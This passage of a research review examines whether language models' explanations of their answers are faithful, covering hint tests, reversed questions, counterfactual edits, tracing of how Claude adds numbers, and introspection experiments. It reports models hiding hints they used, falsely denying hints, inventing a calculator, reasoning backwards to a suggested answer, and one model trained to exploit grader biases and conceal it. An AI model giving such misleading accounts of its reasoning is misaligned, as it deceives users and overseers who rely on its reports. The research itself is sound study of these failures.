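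Siegel and colleagues describe a study that made similar comparisons with eight leading models, using decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. It found effects of gender, race and religion that the explanations did not mention, and some that few people would have thought to look for, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing. Such tests can also produce impossible cases, like the menopause example from the breast cancer records.

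### Contradictions that nobody planted

Researchers choose the hints, words and concepts in these tests, but real prompts contain influences that nobody would think to plant. Karvonen and colleagues found that changing "I love being accepted" to "I'm hooked on being accepted" turned a story from a light comedy into one of psychological decline. In another case, a model invented a file name because it was instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

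Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unreported influences by asking models the same question in both directions. A model that answers "no" to "Is X bigger than Y?" should answer "yes" to "Is Y bigger than X?", unless X and Y are equal. Some models regularly gave the same answer to both questions and supported it with different arguments.

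Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no", on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no", this time on the grounds that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the two are inconsistent. The model answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts at the original question and 126 of 200 at the reversed one.

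In other cases, models changed the facts, giving the same film different release dates depending on how the question was worded. The likely influence was a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type, which the reasoning did not mention in any of these cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

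- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- It did worse on the version whose correct answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
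| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with short extended thinking | 0.04% |

All of these models are now old. The best had rates of unfaithful pairs near zero, but the method detects only influences strong enough to produce a contradiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 2 unfaithful pairs in this test but mentioned only a quarter of the hints it used in Anthropic's test. A low rate here is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning is complete.

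Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the contradictions. Changing the order of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might lead it to the wrong answer through reasoning that it reports accurately. They think this is less likely because the mistakes consistently follow the model's general leaning. Some of the rarest cases may also be due to chance. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

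### Asking a model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask a model which edit to the question would change its answer, and then try the edit. For example, if a model rates a patient as high-risk and answers that lower blood pressure would have changed the rating, the researchers lower the blood pressure in the description and ask again in a new conversation.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open-weight models to revise questions from six datasets so that the models' answers would change. In one example, a Llama model correctly calculated that a box of jelly beans, brownies and gummy worms weighed 16 pounds. They then asked it to revise the problem so that it would answer 25. The model changed the initial weight of the jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it solved the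 revised problem, it answered 26.

The table shows the share of edited questions that produced the intended answer in a new conversation, for the least and most successful model on each task. It leaves out one model's result on the income questions because that model almost never produced an edit for them.

| Task | Least successful model | Most successful model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as granting a loan | 33% | 90% |
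| Whether someone earns more than $50,000 | 6% | 100% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65% | 88% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 42% | 99% |
| Whether one sentence supports another | 23% | 91% |
| School maths | 0% | 13% |

The maths results are weak evidence about self-explanation. A model has to invent a problem with a given solution and then solve it without writing out any steps, so it can fail because of poor arithmetic. The high scores for film reviews are weak evidence too, because anyone can turn a negative review into a positive one by rewriting most of it, without knowing anything about the model.

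Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model gave the intended answer to 86% of the maths problems it had edited when the earlier conversation was left in view, compared with 0% in a new conversation. The problems were the same in both cases, but the earlier conversation included the intended answer. A user who checks an explanation by asking a follow-up question in the same chat may therefore get a false confirmation.

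*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* measured both whether the edits changed the model's answer and how informative they were. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk, but would rate the patient as low-risk at 110 or below. An edit to 110 is the most informative because it is the smallest one that changes the answer. An edit to 80 also changes the answer but reveals little about where the change occurs, and an edit to 130 leaves the answer the same. To find such points in advance, the researchers had each model answer every case in a small table.

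*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked seven models to edit a case so that their own answer to it would change. The models almost always gave an edit that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, they usually changed too little and their answers stayed the same. The paper concludes that such explanations are ineffective at best and misleading at worst. The models did not try to predict their own answers to the edited cases while reasoning, and telling them to do so did not significantly help.

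The same weakness appears in commercial data work. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as two shops' listings for one camera. Across ten datasets, the models' explanations often changed when the prompt did, and the details the models rated as important often did not match the edits that changed their answers.

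Separate explanation programs, which query a model repeatedly with altered records, were much more trustworthy but required too much computation for routine use. Teofili and colleagues then used the self-explanations to decide which alterations to try first, and achieved similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. The self-explanations therefore contained useful information about what mattered, but not enough to rely on without checking.

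### What an omission proves

An explanation that omits a hint that changed the answer is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may still be true. For example, an explanation that mentions a patient's chest pain but not their age may name one real cause and leave out another.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. In their hint test, three small models did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. But when Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer often changed again, as much as 60% of the time in one setting. The model had depended on its written reasoning even though it did not mention the hint.

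They also asked for many explanations of each answer instead of one. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that a tight limit on length causes many omissions. But they collected more explanations without making each one longer, and Anthropic found that reasoning that omitted a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. The figure also overstates how often a user would see the hint mentioned, because a user normally reads only one explanation. If each explanation had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 81% of the time. Extra explanations made little difference when the hint was hidden in technical data or in black squares beside the suggested option.

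A hint may also affect the answer by steering the reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that reasoning which omits a hint is often not purely an after-the-fact justification. The sentences in a chain of thought generally help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help. For example, a professor's opinion might make a model more likely to recall facts that favour the professor's answer, and the model then reasons from those facts to that answer. On this view, the written steps are real causes of the answer, but a reader still would not know why the model took those steps and not others.

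Some explanations omit a cause and also say something false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* mentions reasoning models that falsely wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway. Anthropic gives an example of another fault, in which a model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk. A hint wrongly points to fish, and the model writes a long argument that fish is correct. Changing a film's release date to suit the wording of a question is similar. These cases are much stronger grounds for distrusting the stated reasons than omitting a cause is, though the nudging account could explain some of them too.

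## Do explanations match what happens inside the model?

A model's explanations do not always match what happens inside it. In the best-known case, a model said it had done a sum by the method taught in schools, but its internal computation used a different one. Researchers have checked few explanations this closely, because tracing a computation is slow and often fails. In a large 2026 test, three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not make its ordinary behaviour easier to predict.

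### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it gave 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

Internally, the model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route was approximate and combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit. The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, so for numbers ending in 6 and 9 it got a total ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

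The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But nothing in the traced routes corresponds to carrying a 1. The researchers found the same routes whether the sum appeared as a bare calculation or in the conversation where the model explained itself, so the model had not switched methods for the chat.

Both methods give 95, so a reader who believes the explanation will still predict the model's answer when it adds correctly. But the methods could produce different mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, while a model whose estimate is too rough could get either 85 or 105.

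### How the researchers traced the routes

A model's basic units, its neurons, are hard to interpret because most are involved in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute that imitates the layers containing them, using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9". The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

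For a given prompt, researchers work backwards from the model's answer to find which features contributed to it and which earlier features activated those. They draw these connections in a diagram called an attribution graph, remove the minor ones, and group features with similar roles by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers change features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

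The researchers tested one of the addition features too. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year became 1998.

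### How far to trust the tracing

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. Even in those, they saw only a small part of the computation. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method also does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The evidence that the model uses the two routes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does not carry, since carrying could happen in a part of the model that the method misses.

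The features used in addition are relatively easy to label accurately, because the researchers could check each one against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the tracing method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for research on model internals.

Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B has largely independent circuits for each digit position, and concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle the carries. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could tell from the internal activity of Olmo-3-7B whether a column of a sum involved a carry. But attempts to change the carry mostly failed. One method produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of 64 test pairs in the final version of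 the model, and the other never did. Finding information about carries inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it to add.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that standard methods for studying language models can find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same behaviour, partly because a network may have more than one mechanism that can produce it. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomized network for comparison.

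The addition finding has better support than many others of its kind, because changing a feature changed the output in a specific, predicted way. However, it covers only one kind of problem in one model.

### When written reasoning hides an influence

Claude gave its explanation about carrying digits after it had answered, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that it wrote before answering. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated the square root of 64, as its reasoning stated. When another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have.

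In a third version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning led to the new answer instead. In the square root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested a subtler influence by giving two models accounts of difficult moral situations, with or without a suggestion that the writer of the account was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the first model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and the second's from 76.2% to 72.6%. Of 500 responses from each model, 113 of the first model's acknowledged the suggestion, compared with only 4 of the second's.

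To measure the effect of a suggestion in the prompt, researchers kept the text of a response fixed and compared the probabilities of each next word with and without the suggestion. Much of the influence passed through the model's internal activity at the question itself and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than at the words that seem to contain the reasoning. In one example, they replaced the activity at those points to imitate a prompt without the suggestion. The model became more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious". A reader could not connect such a word choice with the suggestion.

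The count of 4 in 500 may overstate how serious the omissions are. The second model's accuracy fell by less than four points, so the suggestion may not have affected the verdict in many of those responses.

A model can also rely on the steps it writes. Dalton had three successive versions of Olmo write out their additions. Blocking the final version's access to a step where it had written a carry disrupted its later predictions more than blocking a random passage did. This version had been trained with rewards for correct answers, and its reasoning also made both earlier versions more accurate when Dalton gave it to them. "Carry the 1" can therefore describe a real step when a model writes it before answering, even if the same words are misleading when written afterwards.

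### Why the gap arises

According to Anthropic, a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but it has to develop its own way of adding numbers internally. An explanation such as "I carried the 1" therefore describes how a person would have done the sum, but not necessarily how the model did it.

Later training can make this worse. Developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models also tend to agree with their users, which makes their explanations fit what users already believe. Training on people's ratings also risks rewarding explanations just because they sound right.

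Prompting can have a similar effect. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain their decisions by editing the text to change them. When guided with rationales, the models made smaller edits that were closer to what people considered important but less likely to change the model's own decision.

A post-hoc explanation also comes from a separate computation. It can draw on the model's earlier internal activity, but it doesn't have to use the part that produced the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether it does. Adding a sentence in which an expert favoured a wrong option made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Three of the four models in the study credited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4%.

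The models may have produced a reason from the answer alone, or they may have used the expert's opinion while writing the explanation without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for evidence of the second possibility. In the most promising result, altering a pattern of activity that encoded the expert's choice clearly affected the computation of the explanation. But altering a pattern fitted to scrambled data, which should not have encoded the choice, had 61% to 76% of that effect. The fourth model passed one test, but the test compared alterations of unequal size. It is therefore still unclear whether models use the real causes of their answers when they explain them.

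Asking a model for its reason before its decision does not solve the problem, because the request can change the decision. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, asking for the reason first changed from a fifth to more than a third of the models' choices.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the classic evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models' explanations to reports like these and to confabulation, in which patients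 with certain brain injuries give false reasons for their behaviour and believe them.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar case in Qwen3-8B. A prompt listed 14 shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses, about as often as it would by choosing at random.

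Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by working out a plausible cause from common ideas about why people do things. Such an explanation is correct whenever the plausible cause is also the real one. For example, someone who says they carried the 1 in a sum probably did, because that is how they learned to add. A language model applies the same ideas to itself, but it may work quite differently from a human, so the plausible cause is less likely to be the real one.

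The comparison with confabulating patients has another weakness: none of these experiments shows that a model believes its explanations. Models' mistakes are also much easier to expose than people's. Researchers can give a model the same list 30 times, then move one item and repeat the test, whereas a shopper would remember the first choice.

### Can a reason be true without describing the mechanism?

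*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that critics of self-explanation expect too much. When people explain what they said, they give reasons about the subject, not a report of which neurons fired. According to the paper, a model's reasons can be correct in the same sense as a person's if they fit the facts about the subject.

An explanation can be useful without mentioning the mechanism. If a model diagnoses heart disease because of a patient's chest pain, "the patient has chest pain" is a true explanation that a doctor can use. The carrying explanation is also useful, because it shows that 95 is the right answer, but the user asked how the model got 95. The model could have answered just as simply, and truthfully, that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately.

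The explanation about *Phineas and Ferb* fails even by the more generous standard. "It was a popular show" is an ordinary reason with no claim about internal mechanisms, but the show's position in the list mattered far more than its popularity.

### Are the tests suitable for language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be faithful but argue that existing tests cannot show whether they are. One problem is inconsistent answers. Another is that tests usually change an input to see whether the answer changes. This assumes that a model reasons the same way about similar inputs, but removing a comma can change its answer.

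The tests also assume that the answer depends on separate pieces of the input. Models sometimes ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. For example, models have continued to predict a text's sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed it. An edited text may also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, or may contain artificial patterns that it exploits.

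These are good reasons to improve the tests, but not to give up on them. Repeated sampling already deals with inconsistent answers. Making the same change in different words shows whether the wording was responsible, and when Karvonen and colleagues reworded their edits, about 90% of the results held up. Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that if removing the words an explanation cites doesn't change the answer, this can count as evidence against the explanation.

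They would focus more on whether explanations help people make decisions, for example by treating explanations as arguments for a doctor to weigh. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to test faithfulness.

### Does looking inside help predict behaviour?

If a model's explanation is unreliable, its internal activity might be a better guide to what it will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with the surprising behaviours described in earlier sections. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds and investigates such behaviours in four steps:

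1. The model under study responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response.
3. An AI agent tests edits to the prompt, to rule out rival explanations as well as to support its own.
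4. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

Each investigation costs about $1.90. For example, one examined the misread script, in which the function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number. With 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B typically worked through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9.

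| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the numbers do | 73% |
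| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

Neither name misleads Gemma much on its own. Together they suggest a highest and a lowest value, and Gemma usually describes the function as the names suggest, even when a comment explains what it actually does.

The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug to seem helpful. The evidence against this idea is weaker, since asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

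#### Three tools that did not help

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five queries with a tool that reads activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about activations.
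- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen point in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

An earlier method, Patchscopes, inserts activations into an ordinary language model and prompts it to put them into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such a model isn't trained for this task and may not handle the unfamiliar input well. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders are trained for it.

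None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the predictor rated a true claim as more probable than a false one. For Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the settings, and every difference could be chance. There was room to improve, since the score for Qwen3-8B without tools was about 81%. The conclusion was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

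The predictor used the tools, which sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorized, but about as often missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both what an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never that the first caused the second. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The predictor had to guess at the link, much as it would from the conversation alone.

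#### Why the tools work better on hidden quirks

The same kinds of tools have been clearly useful in "auditing games", where researchers train a model to have a quirk and hide it, and an investigator tries to find it. Such narrow training tends to leave a concept active in the model where it does not belong. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation.

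Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit an automated grader's biases and to hide that it was doing so. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same messages, the feature was active in only one.

An ordinary behaviour has no such giveaway. Its cause is usually something the predictor can already see in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". The predictor needs to know whether the model would have behaved differently without those words.

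Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting possible causes of a behaviour rather than for deciding which cause is correct. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tools may therefore add little to what a capable model can guess when used for suggesting causes, too.

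The result does not cover attribution graphs, the method used in the addition study, because the researchers did not test them. They also did not let the predictor alter the model's activations, since that would come close to running the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. They suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case tools would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. They also suggest that better tools might instead be able to extract this information from activations.

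Anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model does not need a tool to predict the result. The tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested but did not mention it. The tools have failed on questions whose answers researchers can check, which is a reason for caution about relying on them for answers that nobody can check.

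## Does a model know things about itself that outsiders cannot learn?

Some models can predict their own short answers better than other models can, even when the other models have been trained on thousands of examples of the first models' behaviour. It is unclear whether models also have an advantage in explaining what caused their answers, because similar experiments have had opposite results.

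A model's explanation of its own decision has special authority only if the model has privileged access, which is information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. People tend to treat self-explanations as first-hand reports, so a doctor who asks a model why it diagnosed heart disease may assume that it has such access. If another model could read the same case and explain the diagnosis equally well, the self-explanation is informed guesswork. It may still be correct, but the doctor might do better to ask a stronger model.

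### Training a model and an outsider on the same record

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the standard test for privileged access. They train a model to predict its own behaviour, train a second model on the same record of that behaviour, and compare the two models' predictions on new questions. By their definition, a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. Suppose a model says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could have reached the same conclusion from those corrections, so the report is probably not introspection.

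In a typical question, the model has to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would answer "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The researchers ask for a letter because a model asked for the whole answer could just complete the sentence, without predicting anything about itself. The models must answer without writing out any reasoning first.

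Before training, the models did about as badly as always guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on datasets it had not trained on. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on an equivalent set of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. General ability does not explain the gap, because GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%. Training GPT-4o on more data would probably not have closed the gap, since its accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

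When GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its predictions about itself shifted too, so the models were not just relying on memorized facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

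Binder and colleagues suggest that models do this by self-simulation. In the mountain example, the model works out internally that it would say "Fuji", then picks out the second letter. This would also explain why training did not help with longer answers. A trained model did no better than the guesser at predicting the sentiment of a film review it would write, or the name of the main character in a story it would write. A model probably cannot compose a whole story internally before it produces the first word.

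Self-simulation gives a model information the outsider lacks about what the model would answer, but not about why. Anyone who can run the model can get the same information by giving it the sentence and reading the second letter of its answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a stricter standard proposed by other researchers, under which a self-report must be more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same resources or fewer. The second-letter task would probably fail that standard. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use.

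### Predicting what would change an answer

An explanation that cites a factor, such as a patient's chest pain, implies that the model would have answered differently without it. Some experiments have found that models predict such changes in their own answers better than outsiders do, and others have not.

Binder and colleagues tested how well models could predict whether Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, after training on a record of Llama's behavior, was correct 76.5% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time.

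Karvonen and colleagues also found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Using the prompt edits from their investigations of surprising behaviour, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict which edits would change Qwen's behaviour, then repeated the experiment with Llama's. In both cases, the other model did as well as the model predicting itself. Both did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without this training.

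Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with essentially the same two models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained both models to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. Qwen's predictions were completely correct 83.4% of the time and Llama's 58.1%. Without training, Qwen's were completely correct 8.9% of the time, and it predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of its answers did change.

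Differences in answer length may partly explain the conflict. In the hint test, Qwen's answer is a single letter, so a trained copy of Qwen may be able to compute internally which letter it would choose without the hint. Llama would need to have learned Qwen's answer to every question. Karvonen and colleagues' edits affect how often a behaviour appears in full-length responses, which are much harder to simulate.

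Length does not explain the "Are you sure?" result, though. Perhaps an outsider can learn from examples which questions make a model change its answer, but not which answer it will then choose. But Li and colleagues found that Qwen had a clear advantage even in predicting only whether its answer would change. Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why their result differs from Li and colleagues' result.

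### Access or resemblance?

A model might predict its own behavior well without introspection. Someone who prefers tea may assume that everyone does, and so predict their own choice correctly. Similarly, a model asked which word it would choose may answer as if it had been asked which word is best.

To separate the two possibilities, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with near-twins. They gave 21 open-weight models pairs of almost identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. For each pair, they measured a model's preference from the probabilities it assigned:

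measured preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated a stated preference from the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own measured preferences more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as a version trained from different random starting values. They found no such difference. Even within one model, the correlation between stated and measured preferences was never above 0.25, although the models usually favoured the grammatical sentence by both methods. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result.

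The two sets of results are compatible, because none of these models was trained to predict itself, and Binder and colleagues' models had also failed without that training. But Song and colleagues have a good objection to the earlier experiment. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, and a close relative of Llama might have predicted its answers almost as well as Llama did.

Li and colleagues did include closely related models when they tested knowledge of a model's internal features. Each explainer model received a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as a list of numbers and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. An AI judge compared these descriptions with reference descriptions.

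| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B's features | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, the earlier version | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with an untrained converter at the start | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a converter trained beforehand | 74.1 |

The related models did as well as the model itself. The 70B model needs a converter because its internal lists of numbers are longer, and a better converter removed most of its disadvantage. This supports Singh and colleagues' argument that a model's advantage over outsiders follows from the architecture. The model already works with its own internal numbers, whereas an outsider must first learn to translate them. On that view, the advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

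The same argument could apply to another of Li and colleagues' tests, in which they replaced part of Qwen's internal activity and asked Qwen and Llama to predict Qwen's resulting answer. Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. But the argument does not fit the hint test, where both models received only text and the gap between them was much larger, so self-simulation is a better explanation for that result.

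### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They then compared how much the original and the replacement helped AI predictors from neither family. The comparison used the top three models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations | Difference in points |
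|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences do not match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful than those borrowed from other models, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model. For instance, they could have learned from any of these models that chest pain matters in diagnosing heart disease.

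Access to hidden reasoning may explain some of the remaining advantage. Most of these models can reason before they answer, so their explanations can draw on reasoning that the other model never saw. The developer could remove this part of the advantage by giving the other model that reasoning. Gemma 3 models do not reason this way, and their own explanations still had an advantage, though the smallest of the five. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection.

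Resemblance could explain Gemma's result too. Suppose Gemma gives blood pressure more weight than other models do. It will tend to mention blood pressure when it explains a diagnosis and to rely on it in the next case. Its explanation will then predict its behaviour better than an explanation from Claude would, even if Gemma has only stated its opinion about heart disease and has not examined its own decision.

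Unlike the outsiders in Binder and colleagues' test, the other models also had no chance to study the record of the model they were standing in for. They had only explained their own answers. An outsider with a few hundred of Gemma's past diagnoses might notice the emphasis on blood pressure. The experiment shows that these particular outsiders lacked information that the self-explanations revealed. It does not show, as Mayne and colleagues conclude, that an external observer cannot get that information.

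### How good were the outsiders?

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a much larger self-advantage. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, and trained two larger models on the same data. They then tested whether each model could recognize behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and giving in to a user's opinion.

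Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random case of the behaviour as more suspicious than a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen's observer | 0.907 |
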